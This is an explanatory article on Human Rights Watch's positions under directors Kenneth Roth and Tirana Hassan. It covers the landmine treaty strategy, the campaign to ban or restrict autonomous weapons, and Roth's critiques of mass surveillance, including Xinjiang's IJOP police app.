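# Kenneth Roth and Tirana Hassan at Human Rights Watch: positions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and AI

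## Human Rights Watch, its two directors and its way of working

Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organization based in New York. Its researchers document human rights abuses in about 100 countries, publish what they find, and lobby governments, armed groups and companies to change their conduct. It began in 1978 as Helsinki Watch, which monitored countries behind the Iron Curtain. It has roughly 500 staff and refuses government money, according to its *Who We Are*. Since 2012 it has also campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, use sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision.

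Two executive directors led the organization through most of that campaign. Kenneth Roth held the post from 1993 until the end of August 2022. According to Human Rights Watch's *Kenneth Roth*, he had been a federal prosecutor in New York and in the Iran-Contra investigation before joining as deputy director in 1987. Tirana Hassan became acting director in September 2022 and full director in March 2023, and left in February 2025. Human Rights Watch introduced her as a social worker turned lawyer who had run Amnesty International's crisis response and returned to Human Rights Watch in 2020 as chief programs officer.

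Roth and Hassan inherited organizations of very different sizes. Roth started with about 60 staff and a budget of $7 million; when he announced his departure, Human Rights Watch (2022) counted 552 staff and a budget of nearly $100 million. A director could no longer read most of what the staff wrote, and by the time the organization was writing about algorithms, specialists did nearly all of the writing.

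### Who decides

The board of directors chooses the executive director and oversees the organization's finances and management. When Hassan left, Human Rights Watch (2025) attributed her departure to differences with the board over the board's role. Her deputy, Federico Borello, stood in until the organization named Philippe Bolopion in November 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Outside historians cannot read the records of board meetings, so the board's influence on any particular policy is hard to judge.

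The executive director heads the staff and speaks for the organization in public. As directors, Roth and Hassan each also wrote the keynote essay that opens the World Report, an annual country-by-country survey. The research staff work in divisions, some covering regions and others themes. Human Rights Watch's *People* lists the two thematic divisions most relevant here under their present names, "Crisis, Conflict and Arms" and "Technology, Rights and Investigations."

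A division's director supervises its researchers, but two central offices, one for legal and policy questions and one for the research program, check drafts for accuracy and balance before the division can publish them. A staff member told The Foreign Service Journal (2023) that more than 20 people, always including the legal and policy department, had reviewed some of the staff member's documents. The staff member also described long arguments over words such as "systematic."

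The executive director can stop a report even after it has passed internal review. The clearest case came after both Roth and Hassan had left. *Researchers at Human Rights Watch Resign Over Blocked Report* (Kane, 2026) describes a study of Palestinian refugees' right of return that had passed through eight departments and was scheduled for publication in December 2025. Bolopion, the incoming executive director, paused it in the days before he took office. More than 200 employees signed a letter of protest, and the two researchers resigned. They blamed fear of a political backlash, while the organization said that parts of the research and the factual basis for its legal conclusions needed strengthening. Neither side disputes that Bolopion made the decision. Roth, who had not read the study but had heard its legal argument from its lead researcher, sided with Bolopion and said that someone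 should have exercised that leadership much earlier.

So the publication of a report shows that the director allowed it, but not that the director wrote it, read it closely or would have put the matter the same way. Anything Human Rights Watch issued in these years, including statements its staff delivered at the United Nations, therefore shows the organization's position under a given director. It shows the director's own position only if the director signed or spoke the words. For example, the announcement of Hassan's appointment credits her team at Amnesty with new uses of technology in investigations, and a colleague quoted in it expects her to handle technology's "opportunities and hazards" well, but neither passage states her own view.

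### Investigate, publish, shame, press for a rule

Researchers start by interviewing victims and witnesses, in private and one at a time where they can. They ask for names, times and places, because details tend to expose false accounts. They put the same questions to other witnesses and try to get a reply from the officials or commanders they are accusing. Where a government keeps them out, they interview people who have just crossed the border and compare satellite images taken before and after an attack. According to Human Rights Watch's *About Our Research*, while the facts are still coming in, the researchers also work out who could stop the abuse, what exactly that person should do, and who has influence over them.

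Human Rights Watch then publishes its findings to create pressure, a method Roth calls shaming. In a 2004 article for *Human Rights Quarterly*, which Open Casebook's *Unit Six* reprints in part, he wrote that the violation, the violator and the remedy must all be clear for shaming to work. Torture usually meets this test, because once investigators have made a reasonable case that it happened, the torturer and the officials who protect him are easy to identify, and the remedy is to end the torture and prosecute those responsible. A failing public health system usually fails the test, because the government may be corrupt, or foreign donors stingy, or both, and experts disagree about the cure. Roth concluded that an accused party with respectable arguments on its side will usually escape shame, so the organization should look for arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, where blame is easier to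 assign.

The article is about poverty and public services, but its test is also useful for autonomous weapons. Campaigners against these weapons say that when one kills unlawfully, no person may be legally answerable. If they are right, the second of Roth's three conditions fails and there is no one to shame afterwards, which is a reason to want a rule in advance.

Shaming also depends on an audience that cares about the abuse. In *How to Battle Abusive Governments?*, Roth told Laczo (2025) that citing a treaty will not persuade people; they have to feel that the conduct is wrong. In another interview, Foreign Policy In Focus' *Kenneth Roth on Why Human Rights Advocacy Still Works*, he conceded that disinformation, bots and AI had made shaming harder. He was reassured that autocrats still censor, which suggests to him that they do not trust their propaganda to be enough. That is a fair point,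 though a government may censor for other reasons, such as to keep its opponents from organizing.

The last step is to press governments for a rule, in national law or in a treaty. Such a rule makes later violations easier to identify. Human Rights Watch, like many outside it, takes the treaty that banned antipersonnel landmines as its model.

### The landmine treaty

In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published *Coward's War*, a study of landmines in Cambodia. It contained the first call for a comprehensive ban, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Nobel Peace Prize*. The following year the two groups and four others launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Human Rights Watch sat on its coordinating committee and chaired its working group on the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. Human Rights Watch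 also approached the 47 US companies that, by Multinational Monitor's count, had helped to make mines, their components or delivery systems. By the end of 1997, eighteen component makers had promised to stop.

States had been trying to restrict landmines through the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva where they have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The forum works by consensus, so any one government can block a result. A review conference there ended in May 1996 without a ban. Canada then invited the governments that wanted one to Ottawa in October, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that even the friendly governments in the room were horrified. By her account, the challenge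 worked because these governments had already declared support for a ban and could not easily back out.

They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, at a meeting where campaigners were present and had the right to speak. In December, 121 governments signed it, and it became binding law on March 1, 1999. The Nobel Committee gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the campaign and to Williams.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the landmine treaty. The United States wanted to keep its mines in Korea and to exempt "smart" mines that destroy themselves, and Human Rights Watch (1997) responded that other countries should go ahead without it. That response reflected strategy as well as irritation. The World Report introduction of Human Rights Watch (1998), released as the signing began, describes a plan to agree on a strong norm with willing governments first, then use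 moral pressure to draw in the reluctant ones. Governments can quietly weaken a text during consensus talks, but once a treaty is finished, the public can see whether they accept or reject it. The organization credits Roth with writing these introductions from 1990 onward, so the reasoning can be taken as his.

Human Rights Watch calls the intended effect stigmatization. A strong rule backed by many states is meant to make a practice so disreputable that even governments outside the rule hold back. Roth was still relying on the idea in 2019, when he and his colleague Maya Wang wrote *Data Leviathan*, an essay on surveillance in China for The New York Review of Books. They wrote that few governments would now admit to using landmines, whether or not they had ratified the treaty. They wanted privacy norms built the same way and warned against seeking a text that everyone would sign, because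 it would sink to the lowest common denominator.

They named two later successes, the treaties on child soldiers and on cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The UN adopted the child soldier protocol in 2000. It still allowed armies to enlist some volunteers under eighteen, and the United States, which had opposed a strict ban, ratified it in 2002. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, negotiated outside the CCW, followed in 2008. It kept a stricter rule, but the American, Russian and Chinese governments again stayed away. The two treaties show a trade-off between strict rules and American participation.

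### A treaty without the great powers

One objection to a weapons ban is that it binds only the states that would have behaved well anyway. During the Obama years, a critic at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that supporters of the landmine treaty mistook the pursuit of "norms" for the serious commitments that a treaty contains.

Human Rights Watch (2009) replied that nearly all of the 37 states still outside the treaty were complying with most of it in practice. The United States had not used antipersonnel mines since 1991, exported them since 1992 or produced them since 1997. Amnesty International USA's *Joint Statement on the Trump Administration's New Landmine Policy* later noted one minor exception, a single munition in 2002.

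This is good evidence that the holdouts held back, but weaker evidence of why. Steve Goose, who ran the arms division, said in the same 2009 statement that mines had little or no military value to American forces, and he also mentioned the political costs of using them. If low military value is enough to explain the restraint, stigma may have mattered little. The way to tell the two explanations apart is to watch what governments do once they think they need the weapon.

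On that test the record has got worse. The Trump administration loosened the American policy in 2020. Russia used mines in Ukraine, and in April 2022 Senator Patrick Leahy argued that joining the treaty would give Washington more credibility in condemning their use, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all neighbors of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Finland's case is especially awkward for both sides of the argument. Hiltermann (1997), in *Statement of Joost Hiltermann of Human Rights Watch*, listed it among the governments refusing the ban on the day of the Nobel announcement. Finland joined fifteen years later, much as the strategy predicted, then decided to leave when its security worsened.

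Despite all this, the treaty has not failed. More than 150 states still belong to it, and armies that once laid mines without hesitation now have to justify it publicly. But stigma seems to hold best against weapons with little military value, and several large militaries expect autonomous weapons to be very useful.

### Technology before 2012

Human Rights Watch's work on the internet began with censorship, long before it wrote about AI. *Silencing the Net* (1996) surveyed early government attempts to restrict speech online, and *False Freedom* (2005) covered online censorship in the Middle East and North Africa. *Race to the Bottom* (August 2006) criticized companies as well as a government, describing the part that Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Skype played in Chinese censorship. The companies were filtering what Chinese users could find or write, and Yahoo had handed over user data that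 helped the authorities jail critics. American firms also had reputations to protect, which made them far easier to shame than the Chinese government.

Two years later, in October 2008, Human Rights Watch helped to found the Global Network Initiative with Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and a group of investors, academics and other rights organizations. Member companies accept principles on free expression and privacy that apply when a government demands censorship or user data, and they agree to let outsiders assess their compliance. Membership is voluntary, and a company can stay out with few consequences. A decade earlier, in the World Report introduction where he celebrated the landmine treaty, Roth had welcomed corporate codes of conduct but complained that most were vague and hardly any allowed independent monitoring. He concluded that governments would ultimately have to impose such obligations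 on companies.

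## Roth's tenure and the campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2022

Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012 and asked governments for a binding ban from the start. It made the demand in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and released on November 19. Bonnie Docherty, the report's author, taught at the clinic and worked part-time as a senior researcher in the organization's arms division. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition that grew out of this work, noted that her report had been credited with starting the international debate.

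Others had called for limits earlier. The international politics blog Duck of Minerva noted on the day of the release that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against such weapons in 2010, and that the group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch was by far the most influential organization to join them.

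The subject was unusual for an organization of investigators because nobody had built the weapon yet, so there were no victims to interview and no commander to accuse. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote of "future weapons" and had to argue from existing law and forecasts of the technology. Besides the ban, it wanted governments to begin legal reviews of their robotics projects immediately, including projects that did not yet involve a weapon.

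The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator and Mary Wareham of the arms division in charge. Steve Goose, the division's director, said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" when armies make battlefield decisions, according to RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in May Christof Heyns, the UN expert on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria, and that in November 117 states agreed to discuss the weapons in the CCW the following spring.

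### Telling who is still fighting

Under the laws of war, nobody may attack a person who has clearly shown that he wants to surrender. If a fighter dropped his rifle and raised his hands as an armed robot approached, the robot's software would have to infer his intention from camera images, heat and movement. A wounded man may be unable to lift his arms, a frightened one may still be holding his rifle by the barrel, and occasionally someone fakes surrender to set up an ambush. Soldiers also misjudge these cases, but they have a lifetime's experience of reading other people.

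The rule of distinction requires armies to tell fighters from civilians, and a related rule requires them to spare fighters who have given up. In 2012 Human Rights Watch said without qualification that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the law's standards. Goose was more careful three years later, in an article that Human Rights Watch (2015) also published on its site. He conceded that nobody could prove a technological fix impossible, but added that nobody could prove it possible either. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a flat prediction about software can turn out wrong within a few years.

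Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, ran Goose's article opposite one by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin argued that human soldiers already kill a wholly unacceptable number of civilians. He wanted to confine autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarized zone in Korea, where designers could work out the moral rules in advance. In another essay, which drew on work partly funded by the US Army, Arkin argued that such systems could cause fewer civilian casualties than human troops. By this standard, a robot has to do better only than real soldiers, who may be exhausted and afraid.

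Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, had argued in a 2013 reply to the weapons' critics that a weapon unable to recognize civilians might still be lawful on battlefields that may contain none, such as open desert or the high seas.

Goose answered that a country with such weapons would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle. This is a fair point about armies, but it doesn't address Arkin's claim about what robots could do. The example of the surrendering fighter is a better answer to both critics, because a fighter can surrender in a room, at a guarded perimeter or in an empty desert, and the duty to spare him applies in all three.

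### Weighing civilian harm against military gain

If the same man is still shooting, but from the doorway of a house with a family inside, the rule of proportionality applies. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying the house is probably unlawful if he is a lone rifleman, but may be lawful if he is directing artillery fire onto a town. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and Goose argued that a small change in the facts could reverse the answer.

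Schmitt objected that armies already use set procedures to estimate civilian casualties before they approve a strike. A person could set a cautious limit in advance, and the weapon would hold its fire whenever its estimate exceeded that limit. This would handle the civilian side of the comparison fairly well, but the military side less well, because a target's value can change within minutes, long after the person set the limit.

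A person who sets the limit, though, has made part of the decision, so the dispute is about how far ahead, and in how much detail, someone may decide. Campaigners respond by demanding meaningful human control, by which they mean that a person should understand and decide each use of force well enough to be answerable for it. According to a count by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate of the April 2015 CCW meeting referred to meaningful, effective or adequate control. The phrase attracted support partly because it left open how much control is enough. A soldier who approves each shot clearly has enough, but it is much harder to say whether an officer does after launching a weapon to hunt for tanks within one valley for an hour.

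### The accountability gap

Suppose the robot shoots the man with his hands up. Who is to blame?

A court could convict a commander who sent a robot to kill people who had surrendered. Otherwise prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes a superior guilty if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a robot has no criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander would have to answer.

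The programmer may have written the code years earlier, without knowing of this battle or wanting to kill anyone unlawfully. A prosecutor would also struggle to show intent on the programmer's part.

Many criminal courts cannot try the manufacturer because it is a company. The dead man's family could sue it, but they would probably have to prove in a foreign court, at great expense, that a secret weapon was defective. American law also substantially protects contractors that build military equipment to the government's specifications.

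Docherty examined these routes in *Mind the Gap*, an April 2015 report. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the report concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability.

Schmitt replied that someone always decides to use the weapon and can be guilty if that decision was unlawful. He is right about a commander who sends an unsuitable robot into a crowded market. Human Rights Watch is mostly concerned with a commander who had good reason to trust the robot and could not have foreseen what it did. It considers punishing the second commander unfair as well as legally difficult.

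Courts face a similar problem when a guided missile malfunctions, and usually treat the deaths as an accident. Autonomous weapons could make such cases far more common, because their users want them to respond to situations nobody has specified in advance. Still, legislators could narrow the accountability gap without a ban, for example by making governments compensate victims without proof of fault. The gap is therefore a strong argument for new law, but only a moderate one for a ban.

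### Human dignity

The last argument would hold even if the robot never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch (2014) told the first CCW meeting that letting a machine decide to kill conflicts with human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one. Goose added that compassion is an important check on killing. A soldier may hold his fire out of pity, even when the law allows him to shoot.

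Gizmodo, a technology news site, asked in reply why a robot killing people should be any more disturbing than people killing people. An artillery shell does not understand death either, and the gunner may never see whom it hits. Human Rights Watch's answer depends on the decision to kill. With a shell, the gunner or someone above him made that decision and could have refused.

That is a real difference, but if Arkin is right and robots would kill fewer civilians, defending dignity would mean accepting some additional deaths. Human Rights Watch mostly avoids this choice by doubting that the robots would be safer. Yet at the same 2014 meeting, it acknowledged that greater autonomy can have military and "even humanitarian" advantages (Human Rights Watch, 2014).

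Goose also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience." He said that most people he met reacted to the weapons with visceral dislike. Poll results were more mixed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015), a review of that year, cites a survey of 1,000 people in 54 countries, 67 percent of whom supported a ban. But at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016, 88 percent of the people in the room and 55 percent of those outside it said that, if attacked, they would rather be defended by autonomous weapons than by their "sons and daughters." The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Experts on killer robots at Davos* reports that the panelists dismissed the result as naive. Neither poll represents the world's population well, and people probably feel differently about using these weapons to protect their own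 children than about using them to hunt other people's.

### Why a ban, and why so early

Goose opposed both waiting and restricting the weapons instead of banning them. He argued that once armies had the weapons, they would spread, and each government would fear falling behind. Dictators could use them for repression, and leaders who no longer risked their own soldiers' lives might go to war more readily. He cited as a precedent the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons had spread, despite early American opposition.

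He thought that restrictions on where or for what purpose the weapons could be used would fail over time, while a complete ban would stigmatize them. He wanted to stop only robotics research that was intended for these weapons or had no other use.

The laser precedent is encouraging but limited, since armies had other ways to disable an enemy and gave up fairly little. A later essay in Communications of the ACM explained that autonomous weapons are harder to ban because they can save the lives of a country's own soldiers, which many people regard as a moral good. The essay acknowledged that the same advantage lowers the barrier to starting a war.

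### Thirty countries for a ban

Wareham made the case to a wider audience in *As Killer Robots Loom, Demands Grow to Keep Humans in Control* (2020), her essay for Human Rights Watch's World Report 2020. Roth's keynote in the same volume was about China. Wareham warned that social biases in training data could lead weapons to target some groups disproportionately, and that small changes to the data could fool the weapons. She also wrote that defense planners were increasingly reluctant to pay for systems that a treaty might soon prohibit. She cited a German industry association, whose members included the arms maker Rheinmetall, that had asked its government to work for a ban.

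One association is weak evidence about military budgets. Wareham's own survey that August listed China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

The survey, Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), is nevertheless the most useful record of where governments stood. Wareham drew on public statements since 2013, including at the UN Human Rights Council, the General Assembly and the CCW, and on attendance at eight CCW meetings between 2014 and 2019. She found that 97 countries had stated a position and that 30 of them had called for a ban, up from nine in the campaign's count at the end of 2015.

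The 30 supporters were not equally committed. Bolivia was listed because of a single comment in 2015. China, the only one of the six heavy investors on the list, wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development or production. The survey could not include the views of 40 CCW members, because 20 had attended meetings without giving a position and another 20 had attended none. The great majority of the 97 regarded human control, judgment or decision-making as critical, many more than supported a treaty.

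### The talks stall

In 2014 Human Rights Watch called the opening of the talks "a great day for the CCW." The consensus rule then hindered the talks, as it had over landmines. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding treaty in August 2018, but the talks yielded only a set of guiding principles. By March 2019 the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating," according to a statement that Human Rights Watch (2019) published. That August Russia and the United States again called a treaty premature. Goose told reporters that the talks increasingly looked like an attempt to buy time, as Common Dreams (2019) reported.

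States agreed to aim for results by a review conference in December 2021. Covid-19 postponed the 2020 meetings, and the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Roth left in August 2022. That October, 70 countries, including the United States, acknowledged "serious concerns" about autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The next month Docherty called for negotiations in a different forum, and Common Dreams (2022) quoted her as saying there was ample precedent for this.

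Human Rights Watch had also changed what it wanted a treaty to contain. In August 2020 it was still asking for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons." On November 2, 2020, Wareham (2020), speaking for the campaign, said that "certain" autonomous weapons systems were unacceptable in themselves and must be prohibited. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting some systems and limiting the rest. Human Rights Watch now takes a similar position in *Killer Robots*, which calls for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons systems. The shift began by late 2020, while Roth was still director, but its exact date is uncertain.

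The new wording is more accurate, because some weapons that select their own targets have existed for years, for limited tasks and in limited areas. A treaty can regulate those without treating them all as future inventions. But the wording is also a partial concession to Arkin. In 2015 Goose had argued that limits on where and how armies use such weapons would eventually fail. By the time Roth left, campaigners were seeking such limits for every system that the treaty did not prohibit.

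### What Roth himself said

Roth's own record on these weapons is slight. Goose, Docherty and Wareham did most of the public arguing. For example, Wareham (2018) spoke for the campaign when the Munich Security Conference discussed AI and modern conflict in 2018.

Roth made his clearest known statement on autonomous weapons at Davos on January 22, 2015. The World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) lists the panel, which included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and discussed how AI, sensors and social technology would change people's lives. *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015) reports that Roth warned against "fully autonomous weapons" and asked the audience to imagine a child stumbling toward the front line who might be lost or might be a suicide bomber. "We need humans to make that call, not a machine," he said.

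This is the argument from distinction, and Roth chose a hard case for it. A soldier who fears a bomb may shoot too early, while an army can let a robot wait because no one dies if the robot is destroyed. Roth's example shows why the judgment is difficult, but not that a frightened human would judge better than a robot. He also said it was better to keep the genie in the bottle for "some of these technologies," but the conversation had turned to privacy by then, so he may not have meant weapons.

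The campaign later listed Roth's appearance among the efforts that helped lead to a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which more than 2,800 AI experts signed within days. Goose had spoken at an AI conference in Texas the same month as the Davos panel, and other campaigners had also been talking to researchers, so Roth's contribution is impossible to measure.

Roth wrote at much greater length about drones. Between the release of *Losing Humanity* and the launch of the campaign, Roth (2013) published an essay on American drone strikes in The New York Review of Books that did not mention autonomous weapons. In the text that Human Rights Watch (2013) posted, he called drones "an advance" for avoiding civilian casualties, because they can hover for long periods while the operator verifies the target and picks the moment to fire. He added that they were only as good as the operators'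 information and willingness to obey the law. His praise depended on a human operator, so it is compatible with the campaign's position.

Roth and Goose weighed one argument differently. Roth acknowledged the worry that killing from a safe office makes war too easy, but answered that unequal power had been part of war since the bow and arrow. Two years later Goose used much the same worry as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. The two views are compatible, since an autonomous weapon removes the operator's decision as well as the danger to him, but Roth evidently found the worry less persuasive than Goose did.

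Roth's memoir, *Righting Wrongs*, appeared in February 2025. Tucker (2025), in *HHRJ Book Review*, says it is about practical strategies for defending human rights.

The drone essay comes closest to the later debate in its discussion of "signature" strikes, in which American forces attacked people whose names they did not know because their behavior looked like that of militants. Roth objected that associating with militants does not make someone a fighter, and neither does carrying a gun in a country where many men do. He wrote that the law requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The same objection would apply to a weapon that chose targets from patterns in sensor data, though Roth did not make that connection in the essay.

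## Roth on surveillance and automated decisions, 2013 to 2022

In August 2019, six years after his drone essay, Roth published *Data Leviathan* in The New York Review of Books with Maya Wang, Human Rights Watch's senior China researcher. The essay, Roth's fullest statement on technology, centers on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, use to collect personal information and flag people for investigation. This system does pick people out by patterns in data, although for detention rather than attack. About 13 million of the region's 22 million people are Uyghurs or other Turkic Muslims, and by 2019 the authorities had detained a million or more of them for political re-education.

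### Control through personal data

Roth and Wang begin by contrasting the old totalitarian states, which controlled people by owning nearly everything, with the Chinese Communist Party, which allows a large private economy and, in Xinjiang, controls people through what it knows about them. Officials stay in Muslim families' homes and report signs of religious belief. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that secretly copy identifying details from the phones of people walking through. The police also hold DNA, iris scans and voice samples.

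Earlier secret police forces could also collect a lot of information, but someone had to read it, so they could watch only a few people closely. Roth and Wang argue that machine learning removes this limit because software can search everyone's records and find patterns, such as "overuse" of electricity, that even a trained detective might miss.

They write that a torturer knows he is doing wrong, but a police officer who fills in eleven pages of data about a neighbor is doing dull clerical work. Other parts of the police then run a program that determines who is to be arrested. They conclude that "responsibility is diffuse," which is close to the accountability gap that campaigners see in autonomous weapons.

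This describes low-ranking officers better than senior officials. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch had named Chen Quanguo, the region's party secretary, as a senior official whom foreign governments should sanction. Low-ranking officers also have reasons to obey besides a clear conscience, since the app scores their work and the authorities detain officials suspected of disloyalty as part of the same campaign.

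Roth and Wang say that privacy law lags behind the technology in democracies as well. The American government has long held that people give up their privacy in the phone numbers they dial by sharing those numbers with the phone company. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in 2018 by protecting records of a phone's location. Roth and Wang also want the law to recognize some privacy in public places. The police could always follow a person down the street, but the expense protected nearly everyone until people began carrying phones that record where they go.

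### The remedy

Roth and Wang wanted strong privacy standards with enough governments behind them to stigmatize the worst practices, as the landmine treaty had done. They listed four aims:

- restraint on collecting and transferring personal data on a scale that could profile whole populations
- regulation of how governments acquire and use DNA, facial images and voice samples
- meaningful export controls on surveillance technology
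- transparency and public audits for governments' machine-learning tools that can affect basic rights

They admitted that China would probably not join, that its residents could not enforce the standards if it did, and that many of the measures would not be legally binding anywhere. Their case therefore depends largely on whether Beijing minds being shamed. As evidence that it does, they note that it organized tours of the camps for diplomats and journalists, including one where inmates had to sing "If You're Happy and You Know It" in English, and that 24 governments criticized the detentions at the UN Human Rights Council in July 2019.

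The criticism clearly bothered Beijing. But Roth and Wang mention only a few of the governments that signed China's counter-statement, such as North Korea and Syria. Human Rights Watch later put the totals at 25 governments against China and 50 for it. Since twice as many governments defended the practice as condemned it, it is far from stigmatized.

The essay's case for export controls was stronger, because they depend less on shame. In February 2019 Thermo Fisher, an American company that had supplied DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, said it would stop selling its human identification technology there. That October the United States restricted American sales to the region's police and eight Chinese technology firms. Such controls can slow a surveillance system down, but Chinese companies built most of Xinjiang's.

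### Inside the police app

Much of what Roth and Wang knew about the IJOP came from *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch study that Wang had published that May. She had obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers use to communicate with the platform.

For example, when someone fills up a borrowed car in Xinjiang, the gas station reads the license plate and the driver must swipe an identity card. The IJOP compares the card with the car's registration, finds that they don't match, and sends an officer an "investigative mission." The officer questions the driver, picks an explanation from a menu, and records whether the case is suspicious enough for the police to investigate further.

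Other missions begin when a phone goes offline, a trip abroad lasts "too long," or an electricity reading is high. The menu of explanations for high electricity use includes renovation, new appliances and being a farmer. At checkpoints, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information from a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app. They examined version 2.1.2.7762, dated November 20, 2017, rebuilt as many of its screens as they could, and read the source code for most of the rest. A man who knew the app from Xinjiang recognized the screenshots.

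The forms asked for a person's height, blood type, car color, bank account and relatives. The code listed 36 types of people for special attention, and the app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious. Most of these tools were foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, but they also included virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. Donating to a mosque, avoiding the front door or being related to a person with a new phone number could count against someone. Few of these things had a clear connection to terrorism, and many were not crimes under Chinese law.

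The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the questions but nobody's answers. They could not tell from the app how many people each rule had flagged, or what happened to those people. The central system remained "largely a black box," in the study's words. It was also unclear whether the IJOP exchanged data with police systems elsewhere in China. One menu let officers explain a missing phone by noting that its owner had left Xinjiang, a move that a nationwide system would presumably already have recorded.

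Interviews from the previous year added some detail. A woman living abroad said that police had called her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had been using her phone number. The frightened mother got a new SIM card using her son's identity card, and the authorities detained them both. A man whom the police had released as innocent set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week later. Officers advised him to avoid public places, because "they update the list every day." These accounts are consistent with the rules in the app, but they cannot prove which rule flagged each person.

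Human Rights Watch also corrected one finding. It had first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Megvii objected, and further checks confirmed that the Face++ code, which was in the log-in function, did not work. The US government still included Megvii among the eight firms it restricted that October.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked Chinese government bulletin covering one week of June 2017. That week, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps. The bulletin is much stronger evidence of the platform's effects than anything in the app.

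### How well the technology worked

*Data Leviathan* describes a government that is "perfecting" social control, but also says that "many of these systems do not yet work as intended." Officers had little motivation to enter data accurately, systems from different companies were incompatible, and developers complained that they could get little use out of so much information.

On the evidence available in 2019, Roth and Wang also overstated the role of machine learning. Wang's own study found that much of the IJOP appeared to run on simple conditions, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Wang could not tell whether the central system used more advanced analysis. The essay's example of electricity use doesn't need machine learning either, since a fixed limit on the meter reading would be enough. The system depended at least as heavily on officials to visit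 homes, type in answers and follow up alerts as it did on machine learning.

That weakens the account of the technology more than the case against the system. A democratic police force that stopped thousands of innocent people would face lawsuits and angry voters. In Xinjiang, where officers had official written instructions that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken," the police faced almost no consequences for a false alarm. The Chinese government claimed it was targeting terrorists with precision, and a crude system makes that claim less believable.

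The pages on social credit have aged less well. Roth and Wang described a plan to reward good behavior and punish bad behavior "everywhere," with a wider rollout due by 2020. They asked whether it would decide who could live in an attractive city, send a child to private school or board a plane, though they did say that the details varied from place to place. The abridged German version, *Die Grenzen der Überwachung* (2020), added that an algorithm might decide all these questions in future.

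Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, and Vincent Brussee, who published a book on social credit in 2023, later rejected the idea of a national score for each citizen. They found that most of the system concerned whether companies obeyed regulations. The bans on flights and expensive private schools came mainly from a court blacklist of people who had failed to obey judgments, usually by not paying debts. Many cities used points to award residency, but under separate schemes.

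Roth and Wang's warning that officials could easily add political criteria was more reasonable. After the journalist Liu Hu, who had investigated official corruption, lost a defamation case, a court put him on the blacklist, and he found that he could not buy a plane ticket.

### Roth's keynotes, from Snowden to Hong Kong

Roth began writing about mass surveillance in 2013, when the American government was his main target. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much of the world's phone and internet traffic the agency was collecting. In *The NSA's Global Threat to Free Speech*, Roth attacked the agency's position that collecting messages does not invade anyone's privacy until an analyst examines them. He compared this to putting video cameras in people's bedrooms and promising not to watch the film.

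Roth used the comparison again in his 2014 keynote, Human Rights Watch's *Rights Struggles of 2013*. He also criticized the rule on phone records that he and Wang returned to in 2019, and the American policy that foreigners abroad had no privacy interest even in the content of their messages. He accepted targeted surveillance if the government first showed evidence. He also rebuked democracies for refusing to shelter Snowden, a refusal that had let Russia pose as a defender of privacy.

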